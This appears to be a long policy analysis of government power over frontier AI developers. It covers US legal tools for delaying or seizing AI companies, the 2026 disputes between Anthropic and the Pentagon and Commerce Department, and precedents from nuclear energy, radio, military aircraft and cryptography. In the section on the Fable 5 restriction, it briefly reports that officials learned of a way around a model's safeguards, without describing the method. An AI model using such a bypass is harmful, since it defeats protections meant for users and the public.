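Truman had other options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already postponed the strike voluntarily. Title II of the Defense Production Act then let the government requisition property, but the government considered its procedures too slow. Truman relied instead on his general authority as president and commander in chief.

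The companies went to court at once, but on April 9 a federal judge refused to suspend the seizure. Another judge, David Pine, then heard a government lawyer argue that only elections and impeachment could limit the president's emergency power. Pine ruled for the companies on April 30 and the workers walked out, but an appeals court put his order on hold the same day. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2. Truman returned the mills immediately, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

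Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress, and that Truman had neither. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's approval. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress has given him. A priority order for a model that a company already sells would probably belong here.
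2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events and on how Congress has behaved. An order to delay a dangerous model, issued without a statute, might fall here.
3. The president acts against Congress's will. He can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress can't take away. Jackson put the steel seizure here because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes.

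A president who seized an AI company today would have a weaker claim than Truman in one respect, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953. An older law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over and operate a company's plant if the company refuses a mandatory order for military articles or materials. The law covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. A general-purpose chatbot fits that description poorly, though a model built for the military might fit better.

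### Compensation and free speech

Even with a valid statute, the government would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which usually means its market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so if officials copied a developer's weights for their own use, the developer could demand payment. Investors have valued Anthropic and OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars each, so buying either at market value would cost about as much as a large federal department spends in a year.

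Delaying a product would cost the government much less than taking it over. When the government restricts property without taking it over, courts weigh the owner's losses against the purpose of the restriction, and the owner often gets nothing. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer that lost a few weeks of sales would have a weak claim for compensation.

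Free speech arguments could limit the government's powers to block as well as its powers to take over. During the 1990s fight over encryption exports, some courts held that source code was protected speech. But courts have also let the government regulate what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

A free-speech argument is harder to make for model weights because people can't read them like an essay, even though the model's answers are plainly language. A company might do better by challenging an order to retrain a model, which it could argue forces it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether that argument would succeed. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognized that some choices made with algorithms are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes.

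### Stopping a release planned for next week

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to release a new model to the public, government testers conclude that the model can break into the control systems of power plants. The company reads the same results and thinks its safeguards are adequate.

Officials would probably start by phoning the company with a request, which needs no legal finding and may be enough, as it was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the company refused, the fastest legal tool would be an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department could send that same afternoon. In June, Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with one, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

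At that stage, Commerce would only need to connect the letter to a ground in export law, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service. It wouldn't have to publish evidence or get a judge's approval. The June letter cited export laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no review by other agencies was required (S&P Global, 2026).

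The company could apply for a license, but agencies can take up to 90 days to decide. It could instead sue on Tuesday and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and whether the order would serve the public interest.

Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual review of whether an agency acted arbitrarily, so the company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Its best argument would be that letting someone use a model isn't an export.

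Courts can block an order before it takes effect, as a judge did in September 2020 with a ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to start. But the administration had issued that ban under the emergency economic powers law, which has an exception for informational materials. Here, the judge would also have to weigh secret evidence about power plants against delaying the release by a week or two. Many judges would choose the delay, because if they wrongly allowed the release, attackers might use the model before an appeals court intervened.

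The company might get around the letter more simply by verifying that its first customers are American citizens or permanent residents. It could then launch to them on Monday, because export law doesn't stop Americans from using American technology at home. A mistake would be dangerous, since deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Officials who also wanted to stop the domestic launch would have to use the Defense Production Act. They could try to reserve the company's computing capacity or attach conditions to its services, but they would need a credible defense purpose. The Act is meant to increase supply, so using it to keep a product off the market would invite a challenge. If Congress let the Act lapse on December 11, officials couldn't issue new orders of this kind. Emergency economic powers would require a foreign threat and wouldn't clearly cover American customers.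 A supply-chain-risk designation wouldn't delay the launch.

To take over a frontier AI company within days, officials would need a legal basis for seizing it, a way to pay its owners, and the cooperation of its staff. Truman could keep the steel mills running after seizing them because the managers and workers stayed. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that coercion would slow research even before people resigned. Officials might get the company's current model, but he expects competitors to overtake it within about three months.

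## What happened when the government and Anthropic disagreed in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic defied the government in one dispute and obeyed it in another. In February the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved nearly all its classified AI work to other suppliers. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company obeyed at once, and the order lasted 18 days.

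### Military use

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department added an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use, so it had only the contract to rely on.

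In fall 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans. He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

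Officials objected to a supplier having any veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's answer during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

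On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

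Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

Officials wrote their justification afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4 he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

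### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Defense procurement law on supply-chain risk | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin suspended Trump's ban, the designation and the contractor boycott | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
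| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Effect | Agencies can't carry out the ban or the boycott | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that no law let Hegseth order the boycott. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it, officials said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only specific reason was distrust of Anthropic.

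Anthropic lost one claim that relied on the steel seizure case. Judge Lin held that the company hadn't shown Trump clearly lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. She also left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

The Washington judges gave officials more latitude. In April, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized. The company disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, according to *Federal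 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker could be enough reason to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so a company in a dispute with the Pentagon might have little defense. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

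Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported a rehearing, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

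The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the military's business but can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers but a weaker one for a government-wide ban, especially since Anthropic had offered to help with the change.

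By late November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What rivals and other agencies did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". On August 31 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Some OpenAI and Google employees took a different side from their employers and filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. Several technology trade associations also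 supported Anthropic.

By September 10, Michael estimated that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude and would finish that month. Work on Maven, a military data system that runs on Palantir's software, had moved months earlier. He told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leading company changes so often (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models and found Grok faster.

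Other officials wanted more from Anthropic. Ten days after the company announced Mythos in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model and that NASA, like the NSA, was already deploying it.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. It reviewed the method and considered it narrow, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In its view, the method revealed only minor, already known flaws that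 other public models could also find.

The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's researchers found the weakness and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an earlier report, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), Chow credited officials with finding the weakness.

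If the *Journal* is right, Amazon gave a warning that could cost it money as an investor, which makes its concern more believable. But Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Nothing in these accounts shows that Jassy asked for a shutdown, and the warning came after officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, so other businesses had to work out whether their software depended on them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised clients to prepare to block or reroute access by international employees and to keep records of when they suspended access.

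Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had worked with the government and Commerce had reviewed the security concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that customers began to regain access on July 1. Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Commerce had never explained the controls. Other developers therefore couldn't learn what standard the models had failed on June 12 or met on June 30.

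### Whether Anthropic kept its decisions

Anthropic kept both of its restrictions on military use, but the Pentagon could still buy AI on other terms because three competitors were ready to supply it. Anthropic also lost the authority to release Fable 5 for 18 days, then regained it.

These outcomes suggest that officials can block a model's release more easily than they can make a company provide a model. Blocking a release only requires the company to comply, and the company loses sales every day it waits. But if officials want to use a model in ways its maker opposes, they may need the maker's help with new versions, and a company forced to help might do it badly. In the military dispute, officials could buy from another supplier, which was easier than forcing the company to help.

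That option depends on close competition. Michael could replace Claude because other models were good enough. But in April no public model matched Mythos at finding software flaws, and White House officials talked to Anthropic despite Trump's promise never to do business with it again. If one company had a lasting lead in something the military urgently needed, its refusal would matter much more, and officials might bargain, as they did over Mythos, or carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. A company's freedom to refuse the military may therefore be least secure when its model is far ahead.

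### Rules or improvisation

Officials improvised in both disputes. Trump and Hegseth announced penalties on social media before anyone had made the findings the law required. Commerce used export controls in a way lawyers considered new and did not publish a reason. The pre-release framework Trump had ordered ten days earlier played no visible part because agencies had not yet designed it.

Courts then applied rules to the military dispute, but slowly. Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the main rulings took about six months. If Anthropic had sued over Fable 5 on June 12 and waited as long for a first order, it would have received one on June 29, a day before Commerce lifted the restrictions. The legal technology company that did sue got no ruling before Commerce withdrew the controls. Courts can protect a company from a penalty meant to be permanent, but they may be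 too slow to help with a delay of two or three weeks.

Neither dispute led Congress to give officials new power to block a release. But the September ruling left the Pentagon with a broader reading of a law it already had, at least until the full court acts. Commerce could also send another letter like the one in June.

The government's informal power probably grew more than its formal power. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

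### Did company control survive?

One reading of 2026 is that company control survived. The president and the defense secretary put extraordinary pressure on Anthropic, and it kept both restrictions. A judge ruled that officials couldn't punish the company for arguing with them in public. When the June order ended, the government had gained no say over what Anthropic would train next. Officials who had called the company a threat were soon discussing how to use its newest model.

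The opposite reading is that companies now decide only until an official objects. The administration withdrew Fable 5, a flagship product, on a Friday evening without giving a detailed reason. Another developer then accepted limits without a legal order. On this view, the return of Fable 5 doesn't count in the companies' favor, because Commerce chose the timing.

The evidence supports the first reading for military contracts and for decisions about what to train. The second reading is partly right for releases, because officials showed that they could override a company for weeks. But the public record for 2026 contains only one order and one request that changed a launch, which is not enough to show that officials ordinarily made release decisions.

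Anthropic's resistance is also weak evidence that other companies could resist. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Before Lin suspended the penalties, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about them. A company that had to wait six months for its first favorable ruling might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

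## When has the state taken a strategic technology into its own hands?

The US government built nuclear technology as a state enterprise in the 1940s and still controls nuclear weapons. It took over the country's radio stations in 1917 but tried and failed to keep them after the First World War. It briefly seized a few aircraft plants during the Second World War but has otherwise left military aircraft and missile companies in private hands. As their main customer, however, it decides most of what they make for war.

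Five conditions help explain these different outcomes: who paid for development, whether a civilian market existed, whether officials could control a scarce physical input, whether the country was at war, and whether the government had its own experts. The state became heavily involved in all these cases, so they can't show how often that happens.

### Nuclear energy

The US Army took charge of the effort to build an atomic bomb in 1942, fearing that Germany would build one first. There was no nuclear industry to seize, and nuclear science was mostly the work of university physicists. The Army hired private companies to build and run the factories and paid all their costs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history, puts the total cost at $1.89 billion from 1942 through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices.

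The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. It was still sensitive about accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, so it agreed to work for one dollar more than its costs. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it also offered the government all its patents and promised to leave bomb work after the war. A history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical library, records that DuPont was already asking to leave in September 1945 and would stay only until October 31, 1946. General Electric replaced it, and the work could continue because the government owned the plant and the patents.

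Congress made state control permanent in peacetime, a year after the war ended. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. It gave the state control of almost everything that mattered:

- Bomb material. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any that private researchers might make later, and had to compensate them for it. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but nobody could transfer it without a license once it was out of the ground.
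- Factories. Only the Commission could own a plant that made such material, apart from research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- Reactors. No license could allow a private activity that produced bomb material. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this ruled out private nuclear power stations.
- Weapons. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year.
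- Inventions. The Act canceled patents that were useful only for making bomb material or weapons, with compensation. Anyone who made a relevant invention had to report it, usually within 60 days.

The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, or using that material to generate power. This data was automatically secret unless the Commission decided otherwise, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone, and lawyers came to call it "born secret". Someone who passed it on to help a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The FBI had to investigate employees before companies could give them access.

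Congress admitted in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses would affect society, and it expected to revise the law. For several years the monopoly produced little for civilians. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the government devoted nearly all its atomic resources to defense between 1946 and 1952, partly because uranium was scarce. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that nuclear power would arrive sooner if industry took part, though he doubted companies would without large subsidies.

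Eisenhower's proposal to let private companies into nuclear power led to more than six months of debate and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history. Democrats feared that it would give away technology that taxpayers had funded. The law he signed on August 30, 1954, let companies own and operate reactors under license, but the government kept the weapons and, for another decade, ownership of the reactor fuel.

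Private ownership didn't remove the need for public money. For the first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the utility Duquesne Light supplied the site and the electrical generator, but the government owned the reactor. Holl and colleagues write that officials faced a dilemma in later projects, because giving more help made a private reactor more of a government one, while giving less reduced their say over how the technology developed.

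The state therefore kept its monopoly on power reactors for only eight years, but has kept its monopoly on weapons for eighty. Even in weapons production, companies continued to run government plants. DuPont returned in 1950 to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials at Savannah River, in South Carolina, and ran it until April 1989 for its costs plus one dollar a year, according to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government paid the salaries and received every patent and discovery.

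State ownership also left open whether civilians or the military would hold the weapons. Under President Truman, the civilian commission kept nearly all of them because of fears that the military might use them prematurely. From Eisenhower onward, the military held most of the stockpile but still needed presidential authority to use the weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A government that took over an AI company would also have to choose between civilian and military custody.

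### Radio

Radio was already a business when the government took it over. By 1912 the only important American company carrying radio messages was American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy tried to displace it. Howeth, a retired Navy captain writing an official history, is generally sympathetic to the Navy's aims.

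In December 1916, before the country was at war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years, arguing that private stations interfered with naval signals and duplicated the Navy's work. He wrote in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* that the power to operate or close stations when war broke out was "not sufficient", because government stations could also serve commerce in peacetime.

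President Woodrow Wilson took temporary control of radio stations in wartime. His order of April 6, 1917, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), let the Navy take over any station it needed and close the rest. The Navy took over 59. Unlike Truman in the steel seizure, Wilson was acting under a statute, a 1912 radio law that allowed such takeovers in wartime.

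During World War I, the government left radio factories in private hands, but the Navy told companies what to make and put those it suspected of overcharging on a fixed margin of 10 percent above their costs. Howeth (1963), in *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I*, recounts that some suppliers objected to sharing their designs with a second manufacturer, until a hint that the government might run their plants made them comply.

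Daniels also used the war to buy radio stations and patents that he hoped to keep. The Navy bought those of the Federal Telegraph Company. On November 30, 1918, nineteen days after the Armistice, it bought American Marconi's coastal stations, except for four high-powered ones. It then owned all but 16 of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

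Congress had not approved the purchases, and at hearings in December one member accused Daniels of forcing a monopoly on the government. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses in the midterm elections. Marconi and other opponents had organized a powerful campaign, and on January 16, 1919, a House committee unanimously shelved the bill. On March 1, 1920, after nearly three years, the government returned the stations it had seized but kept the ones it had bought.

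The Navy still wanted to keep the British out. In early 1919 British Marconi was negotiating with General Electric for exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that could send reliable signals across the Atlantic. Marconi had offered just over $3 million for 24 transmitters. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in April and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also told one of the directors, Owen Young, that President Wilson was interested in the matter. The directors gave up the sale, although they had spent more than $1 million on the machine and had no other buyer.

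Young went to Washington to ask what the company should do with its alternator. The officers suggested that General Electric start its own radio service, and together they drafted a charter in which the Navy promised to ask Congress for a monopoly. Daniels would not sign until he had consulted colleagues, so General Electric went ahead without him. It bought out the British shareholders, who feared that Congress might otherwise outlaw foreign control. In October 1919 it founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

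RCA was private but gave the government much of what it wanted. Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the shares. The board invited Wilson to send a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and Bullard attended 29 of 32. American Marconi's staff moved to RCA and noticed little change beyond the name on their paychecks.

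The Navy's influence over radio didn't last. Young later said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio. In late 1921 broadcasting to the public took off, and commercial companies had a reason to pay for research again. Howeth (1963), in *United States Navy's Contributions to Radio and Communications Industries*, writes that the Navy's use of radio soon mattered less to the country than commercial use.

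The danger that prompted the Navy to act may also have been smaller than it seemed. The historian Hugh Aitken, quoted in the magazine Reason, judged fears of a Marconi monopoly and of British imperialism to be "if not baseless, at least exaggerated". Officials can change who owns an industry because of a threat they have misjudged.

### Military aircraft and missiles

Private inventors built the first airplanes, and the Wright brothers sold one to the US Army in 1909. The Navy opened its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia during the First World War and stopped building planes there in 1945. In the 1950s an Army team under Wernher von Braun designed missiles at a government arsenal in Alabama, while the Air Force relied mainly on contractors. The contractor model became dominant, and von Braun's team moved to the civilian space agency, NASA, in 1960.

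The Second World War tied aircraft makers to the state. The government paid for most of the industry's new factories and leased many of them to companies. It also briefly seized a few plants. In June 1941 the Army took over North American Aviation's factory in Inglewood, California, to end a strike, and in April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which had fallen behind on deliveries. Cold War spending kept aircraft makers tied to the state after 1945. The government still owns some of the wartime factories, including the Air Force plant in Fort Worth, Texas, where Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter.

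The government never took ownership of the companies. It pays for most development and controls the work through contracts, inspections, security clearances and export licenses. This arrangement has lasted about eighty years, and the government now spends more than $100 billion a year on weapons and other equipment under it.

The government also depends on its contractors. By the Pentagon's count, mergers reduced the number of leading aerospace and defense contractors from 51 in the early 1990s to five. In 2019 Boeing withdrew from the competition to build a new intercontinental missile, which left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. A company can therefore turn down work in peacetime without the government seizing it, but each refusal matters more when few competitors remain.

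The Cairo Review expects frontier AI companies to end up in a similar position. But Boeing can sell an airliner under civilian safety rules and a bomber under military ones because they are different machines. A frontier AI company's tool for accountants may use the same model weights as its tool for finding flaws in an enemy's network, so restrictions on the military product can easily affect the civilian one.

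### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear energy, 1942–1946 | Radio, 1917–1920 | Military aircraft and missiles since the 1940s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for development | Government | Companies at first, then largely the Navy | Mostly government | Mostly investors and customers |
| Civilian market | None yet | Messages to ships and across oceans | Large for aircraft, almost none for missiles | Very large |
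| Scarce input that officials can control | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Frequencies and powerful transmitters | Specialized factories and parts | Advanced chips |
| War | During the project, but not when Congress made control permanent | Yes, but the bid for permanent control came after it | Second World War, then Cold War | No general war |
| Government's own experts | Recruited during the project | Yes, including designers | Strong in testing and buying, less so in building | Some evaluators, but no known team that could build a frontier model |

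The clearest difference between AI and the nuclear case is funding. In 1946 Congress mainly transferred property that the government already owned from the Army to a civilian commission. Few private owners lost anything, and the government had already paid DuPont and the other contractors. With AI, the government would have to buy out private investors or face their resistance. Even adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost a fraction of what investors think either Anthropic or OpenAI is worth.

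Radio is a closer match for AI because it had a civilian market. Marconi had customers, engineers and political allies who could fight the Navy's bill, and AI companies have far more of all three. But Marconi's foreign ownership helped the Navy's case. The leading American AI companies have foreign staff and investors but aren't subsidiaries of foreign firms. The Navy could also argue that somebody had to decide who could transmit, because radio stations interfered with each other. AI models don't physically interfere with each other this way.

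War helps explain when the government took control, but not how long control lasted. The nuclear project and the radio takeover both began in wartime, but after the fighting ended, Congress kept the nuclear project and ended the radio takeover. Private owners wanted their radio stations back and civilians wanted to use them, while the bomb had no such owners or users. Within a few years, nuclear reactors had potential commercial owners, and the government then gave up its monopoly on reactors but not on weapons.

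The Navy could run radio stations because it had operated and designed radio equipment for years. The Army lacked that experience with plutonium, but it had more than a year to replace DuPont at Hanford. A government that took over a frontier AI developer might have only months before its model fell behind competitors. RCA is a more encouraging precedent for keeping staff, because American Marconi's employees stayed through the change of ownership. But they moved to another private company and kept doing the same work. AI researchers might react differently to a government employer with secrecy rules and a military mission.

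RCA's founding is the episode most like the informal pressure of 2026. Naval officers had no legal order to block General Electric's sale, and White House officials had none when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Both companies agreed to a request that carried the president's authority. General Electric also got a new business out of it, which made losing the sale easier to accept, whereas a developer asked to abandon a profitable model might get nothing in return.

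### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

AI executives and officials often compare frontier AI to nuclear technology, and Aschenbrenner modeled his proposed national project partly on the Manhattan Project. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or computing than to a weapon. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes this point about chips, and the LessWrong reply to Aschenbrenner makes it about AI as a whole.

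In the 1946 Act, Congress could put all plutonium under state ownership because hardly anyone outside the weapons program needed it. Even so, Congress changed course within eight years because of the possible civilian benefits being lost. A similar monopoly on frontier AI would immediately affect millions of people who use the same models for harmless work. Automatic secrecy would also be harder to impose, because researchers have already published many of the methods for training models, whereas in 1946 most of the knowledge was inside a secret government program.

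Defenders of the analogy can answer that it concerns how developers make frontier AI, not what people use it for. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training requires large, expensive and visible facilities and a steady supply of the most advanced chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on the dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate export controls, has between 6 and 59. On this measure, officials could control the inputs to frontier AI more easily than some inputs to nuclear weapons.

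Belfield also expected the scale of training to keep most organizations out. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and he thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. The data center for such a training run would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and the whole effort would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

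His regulatory proposals resemble the 1954 law more than the 1946 one. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and might eventually need approval, based on a written argument that the run was acceptably safe, like the one nuclear plant operators already have to make. Auditors would check how companies used their data centers, and those that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips. None of these measures requires the state to own a model, so someone can accept the nuclear analogy and still favor private companies under license.

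Belfield acknowledges that his case would weaken if more computing stopped producing better models, if researchers found much more efficient methods, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Efficiency gains are a particular problem for rules based on quantity. The 1946 Act exempted laboratories that couldn't make enough material for a bomb. Physics limits how far that amount can fall, but the computing needed for a dangerous AI capability has no known fixed minimum. If it halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, and a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Lowering the threshold to catch it would bring in many more developers.

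A deeper difference is that a second bomb requires more plutonium, and inspectors can weigh what a plant produces, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free. Controls on chips could therefore limit who trains new models and how many copies someone can run at once, but not who holds a leaked model.

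## When has the state loosened its grip on a strategic technology, or left it to practitioners?

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption between 1996 and 2000, and in 2020 it dropped most of its operating limits on private imaging satellites. After 1975 it left genetic engineering largely to scientists, under rules attached to research grants, though it later tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens. Commercial demand and foreign competition were the main reasons it loosened control of encryption and imagery, while the absence of accidents mattered more in genetic engineering.

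### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments had a near-monopoly on cryptography. U.S. export law classed encryption as a munition, so anyone sending a device or technical data abroad needed a State Department license. The NSA feared that outside research would help foreign governments adopt codes it couldn't break, or would expose weaknesses in American ones.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that its upcoming conference on such work might break export law. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought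 a professor would be easier to defend, and the government took no action.

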